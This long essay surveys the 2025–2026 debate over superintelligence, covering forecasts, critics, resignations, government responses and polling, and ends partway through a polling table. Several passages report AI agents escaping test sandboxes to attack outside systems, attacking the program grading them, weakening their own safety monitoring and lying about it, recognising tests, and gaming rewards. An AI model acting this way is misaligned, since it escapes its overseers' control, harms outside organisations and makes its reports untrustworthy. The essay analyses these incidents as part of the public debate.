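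Their dates have moved in both directions. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their forecasts later during 2025 and then brought them forward in 2026. Critics could take this as a sign of guesswork, but a forecaster who never moved would be worse. A better reason for doubt is how much the dates depend on a few uncertain numbers. The simplest of the team's current methods predicts the "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. With Kokotajlo's figures it works like this:

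1. AI now doubles the speed of programmers at the leading companies, a gain of 1 over working without it.
2. That gain doubles every five months.
3. An automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up, a gain of 19.
4. Getting from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which from the summer of 2026 leads to spring 2028.

Kokotajlo's lower bound for the present speed-up is 1.04, from a study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Using that figure instead of 2 lengthens the wait to almost four years. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about fourfold. With that figure, and the doubling time of three and a half months that the team derives from such surveys, the wait is nine months. The team also uses more elaborate models, and three methods gave Kokotajlo similar answers, but he and his colleagues admit that they may have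 unconsciously picked numbers that fit their existing views.

### A book and a call for prohibition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its argument is close to the five steps of *The Problem*, with more attention to why training would produce the wrong goals. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers adjust billions of numbers until a modern AI's behaviour looks right, rather than writing its goals themselves. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food, but people then invented sweeteners with no energy in them.

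Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to say when superintelligence will arrive, so their book doesn't really support the case that it will come soon. They say that one can know an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. They propose a treaty so strict that nobody could own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

The book became a bestseller and divided reviewers. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, objected that its argument depends on AI suddenly becoming too capable to control, an assumption it hardly defends. If AI improved more slowly, people could catch weaker systems misbehaving first, an objection that also applies to Bostrom's treacherous turn. The assumption of a sudden leap is probably the book's weakest point. In *The Atlantic*, Adam Becker instead attacked the book's effect, treating its authors as useful idiots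 for the companies they oppose.

A month later, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the statement, as did Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Prince Harry. The 2023 pause letter had asked for six months, but this statement set no end date. Lifting the ban would depend partly on scientific consensus, and scientists may never agree that superintelligence is safe if nobody is allowed to build it. Supporters can answer that researchers could first learn a good deal from weaker systems, though someone would still have to decide which systems are weak enough to allow.

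### AI as normal technology

Twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared, the Knight First Amendment Institute published the main opposing case, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. Alexander and his colleagues replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

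Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that inventions spread slowly, because someone has to turn a new method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. They had listed about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, and most still used decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a hospital program for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but then missed two thirds of cases.

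Alexander and colleagues think hospitals are the wrong place to judge how fast AI will be adopted, because the boldest users determine the speed. They cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a 2024 American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up one percentage point from the year before. The two figures are hardly comparable, since the first covers clinical decisions in general and the second covers only second opinions on a diagnosis.

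A better reply is that the spread of AI through hospitals may not matter much, because an AI company can use its newest model for research the day it is ready. In *AI 2027*, that is enough to start the intelligence explosion. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, adds that a technology isn't normal just because its effects are gradual at first.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see limits on how fast AI itself can learn. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they could not safely practise at full speed on real roads, and new knowledge about drugs or economic policy requires experiments on people. Alexander and colleagues point out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the limit depends on how much experience a machine needs, and that amount could fall. Their argument works for driving but less well for medicine, where even a brilliant chemist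 has to wait to see how patients in a trial respond.

The two sides differ most over recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. Alexander and colleagues expect it to take off within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would not lead to superintelligence, because most of what limits an AI system's power lies outside the system. But they concede in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if it is achieved. By July 2026, Narayanan had made this exception part of the main thesis. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote to machine learning researchers, he said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, though he was not very worried about it. The framework therefore gives little guidance about the scenario that worries the other side most.

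Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence incoherent as people usually describe it, because intelligence has no single scale. What matters, in their view, is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and people equipped with AI would gain power too. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander and colleagues see no reason why the limit should sit at the human level. They cite a mock paper "proving" that no machine can be larger than a human, since size has no single scale either. (Is a long thin snake bigger than a man?)

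The joke is a good answer to the complaint about scales, because a jumbo jet is bigger than a person on any sensible measure. But it doesn't address the point about power, which Narayanan made again in October 2026 on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). A brilliant mind with no money, allies or equipment can do very little, so what a superintelligent AI could do depends a lot on what people give it, and companies already sell AI as able to act on customers' behalf.

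On safety, the essay recommends audits, monitoring and giving each system only the access it needs, as measures that should work without any scientific breakthrough. Alexander and colleagues agree that such controls would help while AI is roughly as capable as people. For more capable AI, they borrow a security researcher's joke that a good password will protect you from ordinary thieves but not from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and say it would be wiser not to have Mossad as an enemy. Both sides could be right about different levels of ability, so the argument again depends on how capable AI will become.

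Narayanan and Kapoor class a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals as a "speculative" risk, one whose true probability may be zero. They warn that drastic government measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI proves to be a normal technology, and they prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb many kinds of shocks. Alexander and colleagues compare this view with that of people who, in early March 2020, thought a global disaster from the new coronavirus still rested on too many assumptions. The example is telling, but they chose it knowing how the pandemic turned out. They also mention a false alarm, the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910.

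### How the forecasts have fared

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had been furthest off and that AI experts had done somewhat better. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. When they promised something in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

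| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
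| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most of a forecasting panel | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Some forecasts were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed a survey in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. The same forecasters underestimated the result on a test of hacking skill by 20 points. Todd also found that he and most other forecasters had been right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now. That roughly fits the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's impact to lag even when its abilities grow fast.

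Some forecasts are still slower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence. AI would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person, and more than half the panel would have to agree that it had. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert named 2050 as the middle date, and superforecasters named 2047.

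These dates still leave a substantial chance of an earlier arrival. Assuming the milestone arrives this century, the experts gave it a one in four chance of arriving by 2039, which works out at roughly one in five overall. That is far from Kokotajlo's view, but few governments would ignore a one in five chance. The panel's forecasts have also tended to lag behind events. The survey asked for the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert takes, that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were between three and three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR announced a model that could manage three hours and six minutes.

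The panel answered before that autumn's results in mathematics. In September, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar reward. Mowshowitz (2026) records in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November. The first version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs, was 17.4 million lines long, and Claude later helped cut it to 76,000.

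These results refuted a common objection, that AI can only recombine what people have already worked out. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make such advances in mathematics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd had put the chance of a major result by the end of 2027 at only 7 percent, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving exercises with known answers and making real discoveries. The results also make it harder to argue that superintelligence is far off by citing what most AI researchers expect, because their median forecast on this question was off by 28 years.

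The proofs are much weaker evidence on the rest of the dispute. A machine can check a proof but not a drug or a tax policy, so, as with Go, success may not carry over to other work. Proving a theorem also doesn't give a system any reason to resist being switched off. The proofs do not affect LeCun's objection about design or the claim that powerful AI will take decades to spread through the economy. They are also consistent with a distinction Karpf (2026) drew in early September in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, where he wrote that the AI future is vaporware (a product that a company advertises but never delivers), though AI itself is not.

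### A goal, a job title and a product

Companies had also started using the word "superintelligence". In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control systems much smarter than people, then dissolved it in May 2024 when its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was turning its aim to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Meta gathered its AI researchers into Meta Superintelligence Labs that summer, and Microsoft formed a superintelligence team in November.

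Some technology executives used "superintelligence" differently from Bostrom. Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" for everybody, which would help people reach their goals and be better friends, perhaps through a pair of glasses. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, wanted a "humanist" version that stayed within limits, and gave expert medical diagnosis as an early example. Bostrom's definition excludes a program that is superhuman only at diagnosis, just as it excludes AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at Go.

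Karpf complains that "AI" now covers the mundane, the new and the still fictitious, which suits the industry. "Superintelligence" was becoming similarly broad. The political scientist Jon Lindsay had a similar reaction to talk of artificial general intelligence, writing in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) that the excitement made him suspicious and that definitions were "all over the map". Still, it is harder to dismiss a worry as science fiction when large companies are hiring people to build superintelligence, though the hiring is evidence of their ambitions and very little evidence of whether they will succeed.

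### Is the warning an advertisement?

The CAIS statement had already raised the suspicion that talk of doom suits the companies. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, built an essay in the magazine *Noema* around that suspicion in December 2025. The argument of O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, can be set out in four steps:

1. The loudest warnings come from the people building the technology.
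2. The warnings make ordinary business measures seem beside the point, and so help to justify huge valuations for companies without steady profits.
3. They also cast those companies as the only responsible guardians, which keeps democratic control away.
4. The prophecy is therefore better understood as a strategy for power than as a warning about machines.

O'Sullivan's best evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire him, and most of the staff threatened to follow. Within days he was back and most of the board had gone. O'Sullivan concludes that the company set aside its talk of saving humanity as soon as it clashed with money. That seems a reasonable reading of the company, but it doesn't show whether the board had anything real to worry about.

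Many people add that the warnings invite rules only rich companies can afford to follow. In May 2023 Altman did ask the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". If OpenAI wanted strict rules to shut out smaller rivals, it gave up just as such rules came within reach. O’Sullivan says the story serves companies that want minimal regulation, yet he also complains that Biden's executive order applied its strongest requirements to the largest models, which those same companies make.

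The three company heads who had signed the CAIS statement, which required nothing specific of them, did not sign the October 2025 statement, which would have stopped their work. This supports O'Sullivan's view of the executives. It also shows that people can warn about superintelligence without promoting it, since those who did sign were asking for it not to be built.

Step 1 fails for academics. Bengio and Russell are professors, and Hinton had retired from Google when he began to speak out. MIRI quotes Hinton as giving a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion as putting the existential threat above 50 percent. These numbers are not much use as forecasts, but it is hard to see how they would help sell software. O'Sullivan answers that donors linked to effective altruism have paid for much of the research and helped its supporters into government.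 That is a fair reason to examine MIRI or the AI Futures Project more closely, since both depend on donations, but it explains Hinton's warnings poorly.

O'Sullivan also observes that people have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. He is right about the record, which includes predictions by Good and Vinge. Recently, though, forecasters who were wrong have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress.

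Some of the people who gave warnings stood to lose money by it. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after the press reported it, and he kept the shares. Leike left the same spring and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, so his case is less clear. Giving up a fortune is good evidence that someone is sincere, but it doesn't show that he is right. The same caution applies to the resignation that revived the subject in September 2026.

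## September to December 2026: warnings from inside the AI companies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, wrote on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post drew 159 million views within days, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). More senior people had said much the same since 2023, but Coxon wrote at the end of a summer in which AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers.

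### The break-ins

AI companies test a model's hacking skills in a sandbox, a closed-off set of computers where it should be unable to do damage. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that models had got out of their test environments and into real systems without permission. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, that both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring. According to Newton, Anthropic's models had compromised at least three organisations.

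OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), cited an investigation by METR and described a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. He called the incident more severe than those elsewhere, including at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. The attack hurt nobody and cost little. It probably counts as a deviation, the mildest degree of loss of control on the scale Stix and colleagues proposed.

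In July, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it down, but did not say when anyone should use them. One signatory, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, also published a worried blog post, "An Alien Mind", just before Coxon resigned.

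OpenAI disclosed six more cases on 17 September, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns* (2026). By mid-October the total was 19, mostly from May and June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June an OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

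On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI told reporters that this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Outsiders know only about the cases OpenAI noticed and chose to publish, so the number is a poor guide to how often its agents misbehave.

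### A resignation and a reply

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's value. He still held shares in OpenAI, but those would presumably lose value if people believed him. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He objected to the race itself, which he expected to make companies "skip steps in the oversight process".

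Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied to Coxon publicly. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

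Hubinger's estimate was at least twice the median answer in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and it covered a period a tenth as long. He did not show how he reached it, and it is best read as a report of how worried he was. It made news because he still worked at Anthropic and meant to stay. He had said similar things for years. In a 2022 talk, he guessed that an AI system that thought it could kill us would do so.

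Politicians responded within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Josh Hawley, another Republican, opened a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face attack and called OpenAI's handling of it "reckless".

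### Amodei's plan

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down: AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned swarm might do. He worried that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Unlike most forecasts of catastrophe, his warning included a timeframe, but it was about what a swarm could do, so it would not be disproved if no such attack happened by September 2027.

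His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety promises and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they can find ways to verify it.

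Anthropic committed to the first step, which does not slow anything down on its own. Amodei also said that "pacing" did not mean halting model training.

He said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive or hack to any significant degree, so studying their dangers would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. This argument has some merit, because researchers can learn more about misbehaviour from systems that misbehave. But the 2023 letter had also asked for time to write rules and set up regulators, which did not require better models.

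Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but objected to the person proposing to manage it. Anthropic was ahead in that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf was willing to accept that the concern was genuine, but asked why the industry should police itself.

Amodei's rivals responded more favorably. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post that follows the month closely, reports that Altman said OpenAI would match the first commitment, Musk posted "Dario is right", and Hassabis said "the direction is correct". In 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the CAIS statement and then kept developing AI. This time, two companies made a promise that outsiders could later check.

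### A bill and a president

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted much more. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid companies to develop superintelligence, temporarily pause the development of advanced AI, and instruct the government to seek agreements to prevent superintelligence worldwide. According to SmarterArticles, they formally unveiled the bill on 23 September but had announced it on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so it was not a reaction to him.

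The bill's pause would affect companies immediately, while its ban on superintelligence would matter only when somebody was about to build it. Definitions of superintelligence also differ so much that a company could argue it was building something else. Newton thought it unclear whether the bill could pass Congress or whether President Trump would sign it. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes a milder demand from the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were compulsory safeguards and tests.

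When a reporter in Dallas asked Trump on 11 September whether he worried about extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any." He worried instead that America would be "in a very bad position" if it did not win at AI. Two days later he blamed "very negative forces" for raising concerns about things "that won't happen", and soon afterwards he was calling the fear of extinction a hoax, according to SmarterArticles.

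None of these remarks gives a reason for thinking that AI could not kill people. Losing control of AI is a separate danger from losing a race to China, and a country that won the race could still lose control. Calling the warnings a hoax also implies that the people giving them do not believe them. That is hard to reconcile with Coxon's lost shares, or with what Hubinger said in 2022, before Claude existed and Anthropic needed customers for it.

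The columnist George Pitcher, in *AI alarmism is all too human* (2026), was uncomfortable agreeing with the president but thought there was undue alarm, a mixture of "eschatological hysteria and Luddism". Pitcher suspected that people in the industry bring up the end of the world whenever AI drops out of the news.

### One week in different outlets

Several outlets focused on the alarm itself. Vox's headline on 12 September was "The week the AI freakout went mainstream". On the same day, Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026) described worries growing intense in offices and around dinner tables. "Freakout" is a slightly mocking word for how people feel. It doesn't identify a cause or a remedy, or help readers judge whether Hubinger's 10 percent is reasonable.

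On 9 September the Guardian's UK technology editor, Robert Booth, asked how seriously to take the warnings. He consulted Stuart Russell and the former defence secretary Des Browne, as well as sceptics including Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who said that Terminator scenarios were a large distraction from real issues. Setting experts against each other like this is fair, but it can hide that they are answering different questions. Russell's well-known argument is about what a superintelligence would do, while Wachter's objection was about what deserves attention now. In October, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argued in *Expert Comment* that the public, which funds and fuels AI, should demand more from the companies than promises of economic growth.

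Laura Kuenssberg interviewed Coxon at length for the BBC. He told her that people still in the industry were "genuinely frightened", and that unless AI development slowed soon there was "a strong chance" that it would end humanity in the near term, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). He also said that some colleagues had looked at buying property in the countryside, which is good evidence of fear, although such property would not protect them if AI killed everyone.

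After years of complaints about Terminator pictures in the press, Coxon told CBS News in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns* that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'". By contrast, Markey (2026), in *One on One*, introduced a Fox News podcast with Coxon by saying that AI had moved from "the realm of science fiction into an everyday reality".

Some coverage was openly hostile. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* suggested reading Coxon's post aloud by a campfire with a torch under one's chin, and described being "gobsmacked" that old news had caused such a reaction. The technology writer Karl Bode complained in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) that the industry had talked the press into spreading "doomsday gibberish". In an earlier post, *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), he had argued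 that the panic distracted people from a deadlier problem, regulators that no longer function. On the right, Thorne (2026), in *The Birth of a Panic*, also saw an orchestrated campaign, but one directed against AI, which is hard to reconcile with Bode's view that the panic served the industry.

The computer scientist Cal Newport rejected the warnings but still wanted someone to stop the companies. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argued that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, and that people who think humanity's fate depends on building one first will be careless about the damage they do on the way.

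| Outlet or writer | People quoted or consulted | The problem | The remedy implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | Coxon, Sanders, the UN human rights chief | Companies racing to build something they may not control | Laws and "cast-iron guarantees" of safety |
| The Guardian | Russell, Browne, Wachter | Experts disagree about the danger | Depends on which expert readers believe |
| BBC | Coxon | Companies that will not slow down | Slowing down soon |
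| Newton | Coxon, Hubinger, Sanders, Hawley | A danger that most people had written off as fantasy | Action by Congress |
| Gizmodo | Coxon, Hubinger | Excitement over old news | None |
| Bode | Coxon, with scorn | A gullible press and broken regulators | Regulators that work |
| Newport | Nobody by name | Reckless companies chasing a fantasy | Intervention from outside |

Writers who disagreed completely about whether AI could kill everyone often wanted similar action on the companies. Newport, Bode and Karpf all wanted stronger outside control. *The men building AI want us to fear it*, published in India by Samrat X and Sharma (2026), conceded that the executives' motives might be selfish but warned that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. VentureBeat's editors illustrated Carl Franzen's column *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) with an AI-generated picture of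 a robot staring at knives. In the column, Franzen wrote that he was more worried about people using AI to hurt other people.

### Why it was harder to call this science fiction

The size of the audience is not evidence that Coxon was right. Jan Leike's 2024 resignation post had 6.1 million views, and one in February 2026 by Mrinank Sharma, another Anthropic safety researcher, had about a million. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon was lucky in his timing, because public opinion had since turned against data centres and people were ready to think badly of AI companies. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. He points out that a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one.

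But three things had changed since 2023, and sceptics had an answer to each.

In 2023 the best-known warnings mostly came from academics and chief executives. In 2026 they also came from employees who worked on safety every day and criticised their own companies. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) replied in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that people in the industry are not gurus, that most of their predictions have been wrong, and that working there makes them less reliable witnesses.

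Ball is right that their agreement counts for less than it seems. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and once there they mostly talk to others who think so too. His point about predictions is weaker, since the company heads did better than most in Todd's review of recent forecasts. In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman wrote that for years he had thought young researchers who worried about rogue AI were wasting their talent, and that this kind of forecasting record changed his mind. However, a good record of predicting what AI can do is only modest evidence about whether it will kill anyone.

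The second change was that there were now real incidents to discuss. When Hinton left Google, no AI system had done anything that looked much like escaping. Newport blamed the Hugging Face attack on negligence. He argued that OpenAI had taken a common kind of software agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and run large numbers of them with poor containment, all to do well on a hacking test. He compared this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would go long enough without crashing to win a contest. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, thought anxiety about AI was rational but complained of a "sci-fi rendition" of the attack and called the public conversation that followed "absurd and irresponsible".

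Newport may well be right about the negligence, but the incident is still worrying, because engineers who want to win a race will be negligent again, and nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face or go after the grading program. The incident is therefore much stronger evidence for step 3 of MIRI's argument, that systems can pursue goals people did not intend, than the boat that went round in circles in 2016. It is weaker evidence for step 5, since people regained control. Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", which fits everything that had happened by then.

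As another example, Coxon told Axios that models that recognise when someone is testing them were once science fiction and were now "just a daily fact" of his work. This matters for Bostrom's treacherous turn, because a system has to recognise tests to behave well only during them. But a model that recognises a test may still behave the same way when nobody is testing it.

The third change was in what AI could visibly do. Around the time of Coxon's post, news was spreading on X of OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. According to *What the Hell Happened This Week?* (Josh of Arc, 2026), an unreleased model had spent 88 hours on the problem and coordinated 10,000 agents. After that, it was hard to describe very capable AI as science fiction.

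Newport answered that such systems are still many technical innovations away from superintelligence, and that making language models bigger will not be enough. The companies reply that their models will find the missing innovations themselves, which he calls a trope that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s. The idea does go back that far, to Good, but Amodei, Pachocki and others were now reporting that it had begun to happen, and a claim about the present is easier to test than a prediction. One of Newport's readers objected that frontier models had gone from 2 percent to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a hard reasoning test, between early 2026 and September. Another replied that benchmarks measure well-defined knowledge, not raw intelligence.

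### November: the companies and their critics

The warnings continued after press coverage declined. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He argued that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control, as Forbes Australia reported in *‘Sock puppets’*. Christiano's explanation matches what happened at Hugging Face, where agents targeted the grader, but the three-year estimate is his own judgement.

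On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited its decision in February to drop a commitment to pause on its own if necessary. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. They included Steven Pinker, who had argued that AI need not share the human urge to dominate. People could therefore sign without expecting an AI takeover, as long as they thought Anthropic's conduct did not match its words.

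Six days later Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more capable than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed and others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, though Anthropic pointed out that this would not make a model safe. The Hugging Face agents, for example, had escaped during a test. Outsiders cannot examine these models, so they cannot check the employees' claims.

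On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The Next Web explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

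Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks, without making it better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning was the kind of training Christiano was worried about.

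### What governments said and what they promised

In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. An essay in a party journal indicates what officials may now discuss but does not commit the government to any action.

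Trump, who had called the fear of extinction a hoax, met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the same month. He said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said the countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no mention of that in any written statement from the talks.

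On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his office set out a plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham was making human control of AI a main aim of foreign policy, three years after Rishi Sunak had told people not to lose sleep over losing it.

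| Government | What it said | What it committed itself to |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China together | AI needs guardrails and human control | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, announced in September |
| China | It will speed up AI laws and set safety standards | No date or text |
| Britain | Humans must always control AI | A cabinet committee chaired by the prime minister, and an attempt at an international agreement in 2027 |

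The incident channel may be the most useful of these, because an AI system that escapes in one country can attack computers in another, and each government would want to know quickly that the other had not ordered the attack. None of the commitments would delay any training run. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, although a parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September.

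## What the public believes, and what changes it

In April 2026 Americans were about as worried that AI would end the human race as they had been in April 2023. Their worry had fallen and then recovered in those three years, even as AI improved enormously. Most of the good evidence on public opinion is American. It suggests that many people will agree that AI might kill everyone, but that very few count AI among the country's most important problems.

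### One question over three years

Our World in Data points out that few comparable polls about AI span several years. The best series on extinction comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | The pause letter |
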